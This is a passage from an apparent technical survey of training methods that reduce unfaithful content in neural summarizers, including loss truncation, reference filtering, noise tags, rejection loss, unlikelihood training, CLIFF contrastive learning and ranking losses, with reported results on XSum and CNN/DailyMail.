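On the other two datasets, the error rate rose as copying fell. Rewording the source is riskier than copying it and may account for some of those errors, so the XSum result is better evidence that the reference summaries are at fault.

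### Loss truncation

If models assign low probability to unsupported references, the log loss itself can help identify them. Kang and Hashimoto built a training method on this idea. They first sorted 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% required facts missing from the model's input. In one example, the input sentence says that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new system for personal computers, and the headline is "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday". They argue that a model giving "Thursday" a high probability here must also frequently invent dates for other articles.

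An ordinarily trained model had an average log loss of 34.3 on the headlines that required new facts and 20.5 on the others. Over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required new facts. A high loss is therefore a warning sign that a headline requires new facts, and checking for it takes almost no extra work because training already computes the loss.

#### Why a few bad references can do so much harm

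Like Theis and colleagues, Kang and Hashimoto fit a single bell curve to data in separate groups. Their larger group, around zero, represents valid references, and a smaller group far to the right represents invalid ones. For a bell curve of fixed width, the log loss grows with the square of a point's distance from the centre, so the best centre is the average of all the points. If 80% of the points lie around 0 and 20% around 10, the best centre is 2, where there are hardly any points. In Kang and Hashimoto's example, the fitted curve peaks at about 3, which is also improbable in the data, so choosing only the model's most likely output, as beam search tries to do, would not help.

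A neural network is much more flexible than a bell curve, but the example shows that a network can still do worse than its references if it cannot match the human distribution.

Total variation distance is less sensitive to a few bad references. Kang and Hashimoto explain it through a guessing game. Mix equal numbers of human and model summaries, and let the best possible classifier decide which are which. If it is wrong with frequency e, then:

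TV = 1 − 2e

The total variation distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess, and so is wrong half the time, and 1 when it is never wrong. Unlike with the log loss, no single reference can add more than 1 to this distance. In the bell-curve example, the curve with the smallest total variation distance stays over the large group.

Total variation distance is hard to minimize directly. Training a generator against a classifier, as in a generative adversarial network, is a similar approach, but the network Kang and Hashimoto tested produced text that was easy to distinguish from human writing. They instead looked for a version of the log loss that limits the distance.

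#### The truncated bound

Suppose a developer removes a fraction c of the references, and let p_t be the distribution of those that remain. Kang and Hashimoto prove that:

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t || p_model) + 2c + c²

TV is still the total variation distance between the model and all the references. It is at most the sum of two distances, one from the model to the remaining references and one from the remaining references to the full set. Pinsker's inequality bounds the first. The second is at most c, because only a fraction c of the references was removed. Squaring the sum gives the bound, since no total variation distance exceeds 1.

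Suppose a model matches 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability. Its true distance from the references is 0.1, but the ordinary KL divergence is infinite, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. If the developer drops the 10% that the model cannot produce, the remaining divergence is zero and the new bound is √0.21, or about 0.46, which is loose but below 1.

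The bound measures closeness to all the references, including the bad ones, so it does not show that truncation makes summaries faithful. If 35% of headlines require facts that are not in the source, a model that never added any would be at a distance of at least 0.35. The method favours faithful summaries only if the references it drops are mostly unfaithful. The bound also stops limiting the distance once c passes about 0.41, where 2c + c² reaches 1. Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 in their main experiment, so the bound guarantees nothing there and the case for the method rests on its results.

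#### The algorithm and its results

Training starts with the ordinary log loss on all the data, because early losses reveal little about which references are bad, and even a headline with an unsupported fact can help the network learn to write fluently. The program then keeps track of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and estimates the value that a fraction 1 − c of them fall below. It sets any loss above this threshold to zero, so that example has no effect on the network. For Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto used 100,000 ordinary training steps followed by 100,000 truncated ones. With c at 0.6, the program ignored about 60% of the examples in the second half of training, far more than the 35% that required new facts.

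They also changed how the model chooses its output. Their rejection sampling draws many headlines, keeps the 10% with the lowest log loss, and picks one of those at random.

Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. The combination of truncation and rejection sampling averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human references, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search, and 2.96 for an ordinary model sampled at random. The standard errors were 0.05 or 0.06, so the lead over beam search is unlikely to be chance. The lead over the human references is not very surprising, since so many of them add facts that are not in the article.

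Kang and Hashimoto gave no factuality rating for truncation alone, or for rejection sampling from an ordinary model, so the 3.79 cannot be credited just to truncation. They did test truncation alone on a separate score for human-judged quality, where randomly sampled headlines scored 0.70 with truncation and 0.58 without it. Rejection sampling raised the quality score to 0.92, but the diversity score fell from 0.88 to 0.12.

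### When a high loss is a poor guide

Flores and Cohan tested the assumption behind truncation, that noisy references have higher losses, on five datasets: two of summaries, two of simplified sentences, and the Cochrane reviews. They counted a reference as noisy if it contained a name, date, number or, in medical texts, a condition that the source lacked. After one pass through the training data, noisy references had higher losses on all five datasets, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them cleanly. On XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for noisy references and 0.043 for the others.

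Truncation still reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported entity on every dataset. The share fell from 35.7% to 4.6% on one set of simplified medical sentences and from 69.3% to 42.7% on Cochrane, but only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum.

Flores and Cohan then compared the losses of supported and unsupported entities. Unsupported entities had clearly higher losses on four of the datasets, but lower losses on XSum (0.95 against 1.35). This may be because the researchers started from a version of BART that had already been fine-tuned on XSum. Once a model has learned to predict unsupported details, a high loss no longer distinguishes them. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that models learn such details late in training, and it makes the timing of truncation important.

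#### Dropping words instead of summaries

Most of the words in an unfaithful reference are usually accurate. Goyal and colleagues observe that perhaps three or four words in a 20-word XSum reference are wrong, and the other words can hide them in the average loss. Suppose three invented words have a loss of 4 each and the other 17 have a loss of 1 each. The average is 1.45. A filter that removes the references with the highest average loss would drop a faithful reference with unusual phrasing and an average of 1.5 before it dropped this one.

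They therefore applied the threshold to single tokens. After 5,000 steps of ordinary training on XSum, they trained for another 5,000 steps while ignoring the half of the tokens with the highest losses. As measured by their classifier, the summaries had fewer factual errors than those of ordinary BART, with similar amounts of copying and similar ROUGE scores. Dropping the half of the references with the highest average loss did not improve the results.

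One of Goyal and colleagues' training examples is an article about Lam, a 28-year-old rugby player who has signed again with Bristol. The reference summary begins "Bristol flanker Jack Lam has signed a new two-year contract" and continues "with the Championship club until 2018". The article does not give his first name, his position, the league or the end date. It quotes him saying that two more years would take him to 30, but Goyal and colleagues treat the length of the contract as unsupported.

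| Token | Supported by the article? | After 5,000 steps | After 7,000 steps | After 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Yes | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| flank | No | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| er | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Jack | No | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Lam | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| two | No | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| year | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Championship | No | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
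| until | No | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2018 | No | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The method catches most of the unsupported tokens but misses "er" and "year". Under teacher forcing, the network receives "flank" before it predicts "er", and "two" before it predicts "year", so both endings are easy to guess and their losses are low.

These escapes probably do little damage, because training on "er" teaches the network how to finish "flank" but not when to begin it. An unsupported first word with a low loss would be worse, because training would then reinforce the decision to add the detail. Flores and Cohan found low losses for unsupported XSum entities, which suggests that this happens.

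The method also discards good words, because it ignores half of all tokens, which is more than the share that is unsupported, and a high loss often marks a correct but unexpected phrase. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues did the reverse on CNN/DailyMail and ignored the tokens with the lowest losses. One reference there describes a goalkeeper as "partially successful" in appealing against a ban. Those words had high losses because they reworded the article, and training on such words made the summaries less like copies. They did not use the factuality version on this dataset because its references have less unsupported content. Whether a high loss indicates invention or skilful paraphrase can therefore depend on the dataset.

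Later results cast doubt on the advantage of dropping tokens. Cao, Dong and colleagues compared both kinds of truncation on 3,000 XSum articles, using the same classifier as Goyal and colleagues. The classifier accepted 34.6% of summaries after ordinary training, 36.6% after dropping half the tokens, and 37.5% after dropping half the references. By a separate measure, the share of false entities rose slightly with token dropping, from 17.2% to 17.8%, and fell to 16.4% with reference dropping. They used the original researchers' trained model for the token method, so a faulty reimplementation does not explain its weak results. The evidence that truncation helps a little on XSum is stronger than the evidence that either form beats the other.

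### Checking the references against the source

A more direct approach is to compare each reference with its document. Nan and colleagues removed every reference sentence that contained a named entity missing from the source. XSum references have only one sentence, so removing it meant dropping the whole document-summary pair, which cut the training set from 203,540 pairs to 135,155. CNN/DailyMail lost only about 300 of its 287,112 pairs.

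After filtering, the share of entities in BART's XSum summaries that appeared in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. Before filtering, BART's summary of an article about coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands made a comparison to the UK, which the article never mentions. After filtering, its summary said that the desire to drink coffee may be in our DNA.

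The entity check has large gaps. It ignores dates, times and numbers because people write them in too many ways to match reliably. It accepts a name if any part of it occurs in the source, so "Obama" can match "Barack Obama". It does not check how the summary relates entities to each other. All three hallucinations about the London mayoral race would pass. "Nigel Goldsmith" shares a surname with the real candidate, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" names a person and a city that the article mentions, and 2016 is a date. Nan and colleagues used the same matching rule to score the summaries, so these errors would not lower the 98.2%.

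Flores and Cohan tried a stricter filter that also covers dates and numbers. It removed 46% of the XSum training pairs, but the share of summaries with an unsupported entity fell only from 76.9% to 69.3%. This measure is stricter than Nan and colleagues', because a single unsupported entity counts against the whole summary. Flores and Cohan's version of BART had also already been trained on the unfiltered XSum references, so it may have continued to produce unsupported entities.

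Their results on CNN/DailyMail are harder to explain by the references alone. They made two clean versions of the training set. In one, they deleted only the reference sentences with unsupported entities, and 32.0% of the trained model's summaries contained an unsupported entity. In the other, they deleted every article-summary pair with such a sentence, and the figure was 66.7%, only slightly below the 68.1% from ordinary training. Neither version contained any unsupported entities by their own check, so something else must account for most of the difference. For example, deleting sentences makes references shorter, and a shorter summary has fewer places for an error. Each figure comes from a single training run.

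Goyal and Durrett kept all the training pairs but left individual unsupported words out of the loss. To find these words in the XSum references, they used a classifier trained on summaries in which people had marked the factual errors. The network still received the flagged words as context. Training this way produced more factual XSum summarizers.

Unlike the loss, the classifier used for masking can distinguish a surprising paraphrase from an invention, because it takes the source as input. Masking requires human labels and training a second model, and Goyal and Durrett built separate classifiers for XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

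### Keeping the noisy examples

Filters and masks discard text that the network could have learned from. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, trained the network on all of the text and labeled each example by how noisy it was. The task was to turn a table of facts about a person into the opening sentence of a biography, using WikiBio, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. An earlier study had found that 62% of WikiBio's references contained information that was not in the table.

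Filippova scored the noise in each reference in two ways. The simpler score is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the table. The other compares two networks that predict each word from the preceding words, only one of which is also given the table. It counts the words that the network with the table failed to predict and to which the network without it gave a higher probability. Suppose the table lists a writer's profession but not her nationality, and the reference calls her "a French writer". After "a", the network with the table gives most of its probability to "writer". The network without it gives some probability to every likely next word, including "French", and so gives "French" a higher probability than the first network does.

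Filippova divided the examples into five equal groups by noise score and started each input with a tag for its group. She trained the network with the ordinary log loss and always supplied the tag for the cleanest group when generating a sentence. An ideal network trained this way would write sentences like those in the cleanest fifth of the references, while learning grammar and vocabulary from all of them.

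Raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 76% with tags based on word overlap and 66% with tags based on the two networks. The sentences covered an average of 4.5 table entries for the ordinary model, 4.3 with the word-overlap tags and 4.5 with the network-based tags, so the improvement with the network-based tags did not come from leaving facts out.

She also trained a network on only the cleanest fifth of the data. On an automatic measure that takes the table into account, its precision was 76.3, barely above the 75.9 from ordinary training, and recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Using tags based on word overlap gave a precision of 79.5 and a recall of 40.9, so tagging noisy examples worked better than removing them, at least on this dataset.

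With the tags, BLEU, which measures word overlap with the references, fell from 41.0 to about 36, though some drop is expected if the references contain unsupported words. The tags also depend on a good noise score. A score based on word overlap with the source treats fair inferences as noise, such as calling someone a footballer when the table lists only his clubs. It would suit XSum poorly, because more than a third of the words in the XSum references do not occur in the article. Filippova did not test news summaries.

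#### Learning to reject a word

Cao, Dong and colleagues gave the network a way to opt out of a prediction. They added one extra option, rejection, to its vocabulary. Let r be the probability of rejection at some position, and q the probability that the network gives the reference's token once rejection is set aside. The loss at that position is:

−(1 − r) log q − α log(1 − r)

The first term is the ordinary log loss, scaled down as r grows. The second is a penalty that stops the network from rejecting everything, and α sets its strength. Cao, Dong and colleagues used α = 1.

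With this setting, rejection lowers the total loss only when the ordinary loss, ℓ = −log q, is above 1, which means that q is below 0.37. The best r is then 1 − 1/ℓ, and the total is 1 + log ℓ. Suppose "£12.8m" is a single token and the network gives it a probability of 0.01. The ordinary loss is 4.61. Rejecting with probability 0.78 minimizes the total, lowering it to 2.53, and reduces the training signal for the figure to 22% of its ordinary strength. Rejection thus reduces an example's influence gradually, whereas loss truncation either counts the example or ignores it.

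The network must set r before it sees the reference's token, so it has to learn which contexts tend to lead to unpredictable words, and it can use that knowledge when it writes. Words are also unpredictable when journalists choose freely between good synonyms, so Cao, Dong and colleagues applied the new loss only to entities. When the model generates a summary, beam search subtracts a penalty from candidates that contain words with a high rejection probability, and the rejection option itself is never written. For the Manchester article, the model trained this way wrote only that details of the new centre had emerged, with no sum of money.

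Two classifiers and an entity measure all showed improvement on XSum:

| Training and decoding | Accepted by Goyal and Durrett's classifier | Accepted by a second classifier, FactCC | False entities | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 34.6% | 22.8% | 17.2% | 45.1 |
| Rejection loss, no penalty in beam search | 39.1% | 26.1% | 13.5% | 45.1 |
| Rejection loss, strongest penalty | 43.4% | 32.3% | 10.8% | 41.4 |

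People also compared summaries of 150 articles, with the rejection model using a milder penalty. They judged its summary more faithful than the ordinary model's in 39.3% of cases and less faithful in 23.3%. In the rest, they rated the two equally factual or equally non-factual. Compared with token-level truncation, the rejection model was judged more faithful in 32.0% of cases (48 articles) and less faithful in 26.0% (39 articles), a difference small enough to be chance.

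On a set of BART summaries with human labels, the model rejected 77.6% of the false entities, 13.0% of the entities that the article supported, and 25.4% of those that were true but missing from the article. Doubling α reduced the rejection of true entities from about 15% to 6.8%, but it also reduced the rejection of false ones to 68.7%.

Cao, Dong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which loss truncation shares. Some faithful references are hard to predict, for instance because the writer did arithmetic with figures in the article. The network might learn to reject such cases instead of learning to solve them. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. The method also needs a wide search, because when the model took the most likely word at each step, its error rate was almost the same as ordinary BART's.

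### Newer training sets

These methods date mostly from 2020 to 2024, when researchers fine-tuned summarizers on hundreds of thousands of references, too many to check by hand. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still lists noisy, outdated or contradictory training data as a possible cause of unsupported text.

Large pretrained models need fewer examples, which makes it practical to correct references instead of discarding them. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) removed the hallucinations from summaries of hospital stays by hand. It needed only 100 examples to fine-tune Llama 2 70B and five to prompt GPT-4.

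Language models can also write the training summaries. Because readers often rate the standard references poorly, Huang and colleagues built a dataset of model-written summaries with the unfaithful passages labeled. They used the unfaithful summaries to train models on what to avoid. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes a system that deliberately produces unfaithful summaries by inserting unsupported statements into good ones.

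## The view that the model must be shown wrong summaries

Cleaning the references removes bad examples, but the model still learns to imitate every summary that remains. Some researchers therefore blame the log loss itself, because it never marks any summary as wrong. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) argue that training on references alone does not guarantee that a model can distinguish a reference from an incorrect summary. They add incorrect summaries to the training data and a term to the loss that separates them from the references.

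*BRIO* (Liu et al., 2022) makes a similar argument about whole summaries. A model with zero log loss would give the reference all the probability and every other summary none, so the loss does not determine which of two other summaries should be more probable. In use, a summarizer rarely reproduces the reference, and what it writes depends on how it ranks the other summaries.

### How well ordinary models rank summaries

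Liu and colleagues had BART write several summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article and picked out the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. BART gave the higher-scoring one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Searching harder for probable summaries also made the results worse, with BART's ROUGE-1 score falling from 44.3 to 42.8 when beam search kept 100 partial summaries at each step instead of 4.

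But ROUGE does not measure faithfulness, and ordinary models do better at choosing between a faithful and an unfaithful summary. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) paired faithful summaries with unfaithful ones and checked which of the two a language model scored higher. The score was the average log probability per token with the article as input, minus the same average without it, so that a summary would not score higher just because it was a common sort of sentence. The faithful summaries were references that the researchers had checked and, for about 90% of the XSum articles, edited. The unfaithful ones came from trained summarizers.

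BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model not fine-tuned on these datasets, scored the faithful summary above the unfaithful one 72.4% of the time on XSum. Ordinary next-word training had therefore taught it a good deal about what an article supports, without any examples marked as false. But when the unfaithful summary consisted of sentences copied from a CNN/DailyMail article, BLOOM scored the faithful one higher only 9.6% of the time. Copied sentences can mislead out of context, for instance if "he" ends up after the wrong name. The models also scored faithful copied summaries above the references, so the copying itself raised the score.

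Two families of models trained on XSum did worse on it than models that were not. Tam and colleagues suggest that the unsupported facts in XSum's references may be the reason, which would fit the view that the references are at fault.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a simple way to tell a model that a word is wrong. They add a second term to the log loss at each position:

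loss = −log p(reference's token) − α log(1 − p(bad token))

The number α sets the weight of the new term, and if there are several bad tokens, each adds a term. In the Leeds example, if the model gives the false "Fifty" a probability of 0.4, the new term is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. At a probability of 0.05, the term is only 0.05, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

The table shows how this changes the gradients from the earlier example, with α set to 1 and "Fifty" marked as bad. A positive gradient means training lowers the word's score.

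| Word | Probability | Gradient, log loss alone | Gradient with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty" (the reference's word) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| "Fifty" (false) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Around" (also true) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With the new term, training pushes the false word down three times as hard as the true alternative, instead of equally hard.

Welleck and colleagues designed the method to stop repetition. When their language model continued a text by always taking the most likely word, 43% of its word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. A program can find repeated words by itself, but to use the method for faithfulness, someone or something has to determine which words are false.

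Cao and Wang tested a version that avoids this problem by penalizing every word of an unfaithful summary, including the true ones. Suppose the false summary is "Forty jobs lost as Sheffield factory closes". Its first four words match the reference's, so the log loss raises their probability while the penalty lowers it. With equal weights, the two terms for a shared word sum to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training would then keep the model from becoming confident about correct words. Huang and colleagues use passage labels from GPT-4o, which let training target the unfaithful words.

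Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022), in *ED-FAITH*, tested whether the unlikelihood term makes a model's probabilities a better guide to faithfulness. For summaries of chat conversations, they compared BART's probabilities with human ratings of faithfulness. A version of BART trained on news had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the ratings. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference summaries of conversations accounted for most of the improvement, raising the correlation to 0.33. Adding three kinds of false summary with the unlikelihood term raised it only to 0.34.

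### CLIFF

#### The errors that summarizers make

Before designing false summaries, Cao and Wang studied the errors in summaries that models had generated. They used fine-tuned versions of BART and PEGASUS to produce 600 summaries of 150 articles from each of two datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Two annotators marked intrinsic and extrinsic errors. If Wikipedia confirmed an addition, they put it in a separate category, world knowledge.

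On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. These figures leave out additions that were true, so the share of summaries with any content from outside the article may be higher. The annotators disagreed fairly often before they discussed their differences, with a kappa of 0.35 on XSum, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models tended to give a low probability to the first token of a name or number that was an extrinsic error. In one summary, BART wrote that "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game" was against Manchester City. The opponent was wrong, and the first token of its name had a probability of 0.10. "Wayne" was also missing from the article, but it was correct and had a probability of 0.92. Later tokens of a false name usually had high probabilities, just as "er" was easy to predict after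 "flank" in the rugby example.

#### Six ways to build a negative sample

Earlier researchers had made false summaries with simple rules. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes a method that replaces a name or number with another from the article. The method could swap a person for a place, turning "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Cao and Wang allow swaps only between items of the same type and add methods that use language models.

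The table shows their methods applied to one XSum reference, in which the animal charity RSPCA says a "rare" short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire is recovering well.

| Method | How it works | Result for the owl |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | Found in Bettisfield |
| Mask and fill, one name | Hide a name and let BART fill the gap without seeing the article | Found in a field in South Yorkshire |
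| Mask and fill, a relation | Hide two grammatically linked phrases and let BART fill both | Found dead in London |
| Regeneration from a name | Keep the text before a name and let a summarizer that has read the article write the rest | Found in Nottinghamshire, now at a wildlife centre |
| Regeneration from a relation | The same, but cut before a linked pair of phrases | Found in the grounds of a former coal mine, in care in Somerset |
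| Low-confidence output | Keep a summary the model wrote itself if it was unsure of a name or number | An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

Entity swaps produce only intrinsic errors, because the replacement comes from the article. Mask and fill produces more extrinsic errors, but because BART is not given the article, the result can be off topic and too easy to recognize as false. Regeneration stays closer to the article. The last method treats a summary as negative if the first token of any name or number in it has a probability below 0.21, a threshold Cao and Wang chose using their annotations.

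#### The contrastive loss

CLIFF uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent members of one group similarly and members of another group differently. The positive group P holds the reference and a paraphrase of it, made by translating it into German and back. Cao and Wang drop the paraphrase if it introduces a new name. The negative group N holds the false summaries. For two positive summaries i and j, the loss is:

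−log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(h_i, h_k)/τ) ]

- h_i is a list of numbers that represents summary i. It is the average of the decoder's final outputs over all the summary's tokens, passed through a small extra network.
- sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
- The sum over k covers all the positive and negative summaries except i itself.
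- τ, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Cao and Wang set it to 1.

The loss for an article is the average over pairs of positive summaries. With two positives and five negatives, the sum has six terms. If all the summaries are equally similar, the fraction is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. If the two positives point the same way and all five negatives point the opposite way, the loss falls to 0.52, the lowest value possible with these settings.

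Cao and Wang add this term to the ordinary log loss with equal weight. It separates the network's internal representations of true and false summaries. Unlike the unlikelihood term, it does not contain the probability of any summary, so any effect on what the network writes is indirect.

#### Results

Cao and Wang's main automatic measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from the summary and from the article, answers each set using the other text, and scores how well the answers agree. They had three people compare summaries of 100 articles per dataset with those of an ordinary BART summarizer. For entailment reranking, they left the ordinary summarizer unchanged and used an entailment classifier to choose among its beam-search candidates.

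| Method | QuestEval, XSum | More / less faithful than log loss, XSum | More / less faithful than log loss, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 33.09 | – | – |
| Entailment reranking | 32.95 | 23.7% / 4.7% | 4.7% / 0.7% |
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill negatives | 33.21 | 26.3% / 11.7% | 17.3% / 3.0% |
| CLIFF, other articles' summaries as negatives | 33.18 | 21.7% / 10.3% | 20.7% / 2.3% |
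| CLIFF, low-confidence outputs as negatives | 33.35 | 31.3% / 7.0% | 20.0% / 2.3% |

CLIFF with low-confidence outputs as negative samples did best on XSum by both measures, although most comparisons were ties. With the same negative samples, CLIFF scored higher on QuestEval than unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and 11 of 14 with PEGASUS. Unlikelihood training sometimes did worse than the log loss alone, as it did on XSum with low-confidence outputs as negatives, where it scored 32.01.

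One article about a politician's tweet uses the abbreviation UDR, for Ulster Defence Regiment. The ordinary model wrote "Ulster Unionist Party (UDR)", whereas CLIFF gave the regiment's name correctly. The annotators found that the CLIFF models replaced wrong details with right ones more often than unlikelihood training or reranking did. Still, they judged CLIFF's XSum summaries less informative than the ordinary model's in 13.0% of cases and more informative in 8.7%. On CNN/DailyMail, they judged CLIFF's summaries less informative in 8.7% of cases and more informative in 15.7%.

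Two of the comparisons weaken the case for carefully built negative samples. On CNN/DailyMail, CLIFF did just as well when its negatives were summaries of other articles, which contain no subtle errors about the source article, so the gain there may come from the contrastive term in general. On XSum, low-confidence outputs worked clearly better as negatives, so the content of the negatives seems to matter more on that dataset.

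Entailment reranking also did well with the human judges on XSum, even though its QuestEval score was lower than the ordinary model's. The summaries to which an ordinary model assigns high probability often include a more faithful one, and a separate classifier can sometimes find it. That classifier was trained using rule-based false summaries, so the result still supports using negative samples, but not necessarily to train the summarizer.

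### Ranking losses

Contrastive learning sorts summaries into two groups. A ranking loss puts them in order, and it acts directly on the probabilities that the model uses when it writes. Liu and colleagues have a trained summarizer produce several candidates for each article and rank them by a quality score. For every pair of candidates, they then add:

max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin)

Here f is the log probability of a summary, adjusted for its length. The loss is zero if the better summary's f exceeds the worse one's by at least the margin, which grows with the distance between the two in the ranking.

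The model in the earlier table gives "Forty" a probability of 0.6, "Fifty" 0.4, "closes" 0.9 and "shuts" 0.1. If it is certain of the five words in between, the faithful candidate "Forty jobs lost as Leeds factory shuts" has an average log probability of −0.40 per word, and the false candidate "Fifty jobs lost as Leeds factory closes" has −0.15. With a margin of 0.1, the ranking loss is −0.15 + 0.40 + 0.1, or about 0.35. Training has to raise the faithful candidate's probability relative to the false one's until the faithful candidate ranks higher, so that the high probability of "closes" no longer makes up for a false number.

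This works only if the quality score ranks the faithful candidate higher. Liu and colleagues used ROUGE, which gives these two candidates the same score because each shares six of its seven words, and five of its six pairs of adjacent words, with the reference.

The method was very effective at improving ROUGE. The share of pairs in which the better candidate had the higher probability rose from 54.8% to 79.6%. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 47.8, and a wider beam search now improved it further. Liu and colleagues kept the log loss in the total loss because a model trained only on the ranking loss can lose the ability to write summaries, though it can still score them.

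Training with the ranking loss also removed an unwanted phrase that BART had learned from its references. About 3% of the CNN/DailyMail test references contain "click here", which originally pointed to a link. BART produced the phrase in 96 of its 11,490 test summaries, and the model trained with the ranking loss never did. Liu and colleagues think training made the phrase less probable because candidates containing it rarely scored well. Comparing candidates can therefore correct some faults in the references without anyone having to identify them.

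Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, kept the same loss but ranked the candidates by faithfulness. They tried two scores. BARTScore is the log probability that a separate BART model assigns to the summary given the source. DAE is Goyal and Durrett's error classifier, which checks each grammatical link between words in the summary against the source. Chern and colleagues fine-tuned on only 1,000 articles per dataset, and an expert judged whether everything in each summary appeared in the article.

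| Ranking score | Fully supported, CNN/DailyMail | Fully supported, XSum | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 38% | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| BARTScore | 99% | 51% | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| DAE | 99% | 50% | 42.2 | 44.4 |

These gains are larger than CLIFF's, but the two studies are hard to compare. The baseline here is a model ranked by ROUGE, so the table shows the effect of changing the score, not the gain over ordinary log-loss training. The judgements also come from a single annotator, who read 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 200 XSum articles. About half the XSum summaries still contained something unsupported.

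### Made-up errors and real ones

The main objection to negative samples is that artificial errors differ from the errors models make. Goyal and Durrett provide the best evidence for it in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They trained classifiers to detect unfaithful summaries using artificial errors, which came from rule-based changes such as entity swaps and from low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on new artificial errors. On real summaries from XSum models, they scored between 51% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained instead on 2,000 summaries with human labels scored between 66% and 79%.

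The mismatch arises because swapping in names from the article can create only intrinsic errors, while 60% of the errors in a sample of 100 XSum summaries by BART were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, where most errors are intrinsic, classifiers trained on the rule-based changes reached about 75%. The best classifier trained on human-labeled XSum summaries scored 56% on CNN/DailyMail, so even real errors from one dataset may be poor training material for another.

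Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, used entity swaps to train a classifier that helps correct finished summaries. Their program replaces a suspicious name or number with others of the same type from the article, and the classifier picks the best version. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share that two experts judged faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. Extrinsic errors fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic errors rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. Sometimes the article contained no correct replacement, as when a summary said that former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at 87 and the program changed his age to 39.

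Both studies concern classifiers, which have to recognize real errors. A summarizer only has to make fewer of them, so artificial errors could be more useful for training summarizers than these results suggest. In Cao and Wang's experiments, the kind of wrong summary used in training made little difference to the automatic score. On XSum with BART, training with entity swaps gave a QuestEval score of 33.30, and training with low-confidence outputs gave 33.35. The study did not test whether people would notice a difference, because the human judges did not see summaries from CLIFF models trained on artificial errors.

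#### Using the model's own likely errors

Cao and Wang answer the objection by using the summarizer's own low-confidence outputs, so any errors in them are ones the model actually makes. The unlikelihood term suggests why this could matter. A false word with a probability of 0.05 adds a tenth as much to the loss as one with a probability of 0.4, so the model learns almost nothing from an error it would never make.

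In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on long clinical, chemical and biomedical documents. They produced 66 true and false versions of each reference and trained with a contrastive loss like CLIFF's, using two true and two false versions at a time. The false versions were all artificial, but the researchers varied how they chose them. In the "hard" condition, they picked the false versions to which the model assigned the highest probability and the true versions to which it assigned the lowest. In the "easy" condition, they did the opposite.

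A combined faithfulness score rose by an average of 0.18 standard deviations across the three datasets in the hard condition, 0.13 with a random choice, and 0.08 in the easy condition. Most of the hard condition's advantage over the easy one came from the chemistry papers, where the score rose by 0.22 in the hard condition and hardly at all in the easy one. The two conditions did equally well on clinical notes, and a random choice did slightly better than the hard condition on biomedical papers.

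Chemists also read summaries of 25 of the chemistry papers. They found an average of 1.9 errors per summary from the hard condition and 3.2 from the ordinary model, but ranked the hard condition's summaries slightly lower for relevance. An automatic relevance score for the chemistry papers also fell by 0.23 standard deviations.

Low confidence is an imperfect sign of an error. For Cao and Wang's annotated BART summaries, their confidence threshold had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74 on XSum and only 40 on CNN/DailyMail. Some of the negative samples must therefore be faithful summaries, which training treats as wrong. The threshold also misses errors the model makes with confidence.

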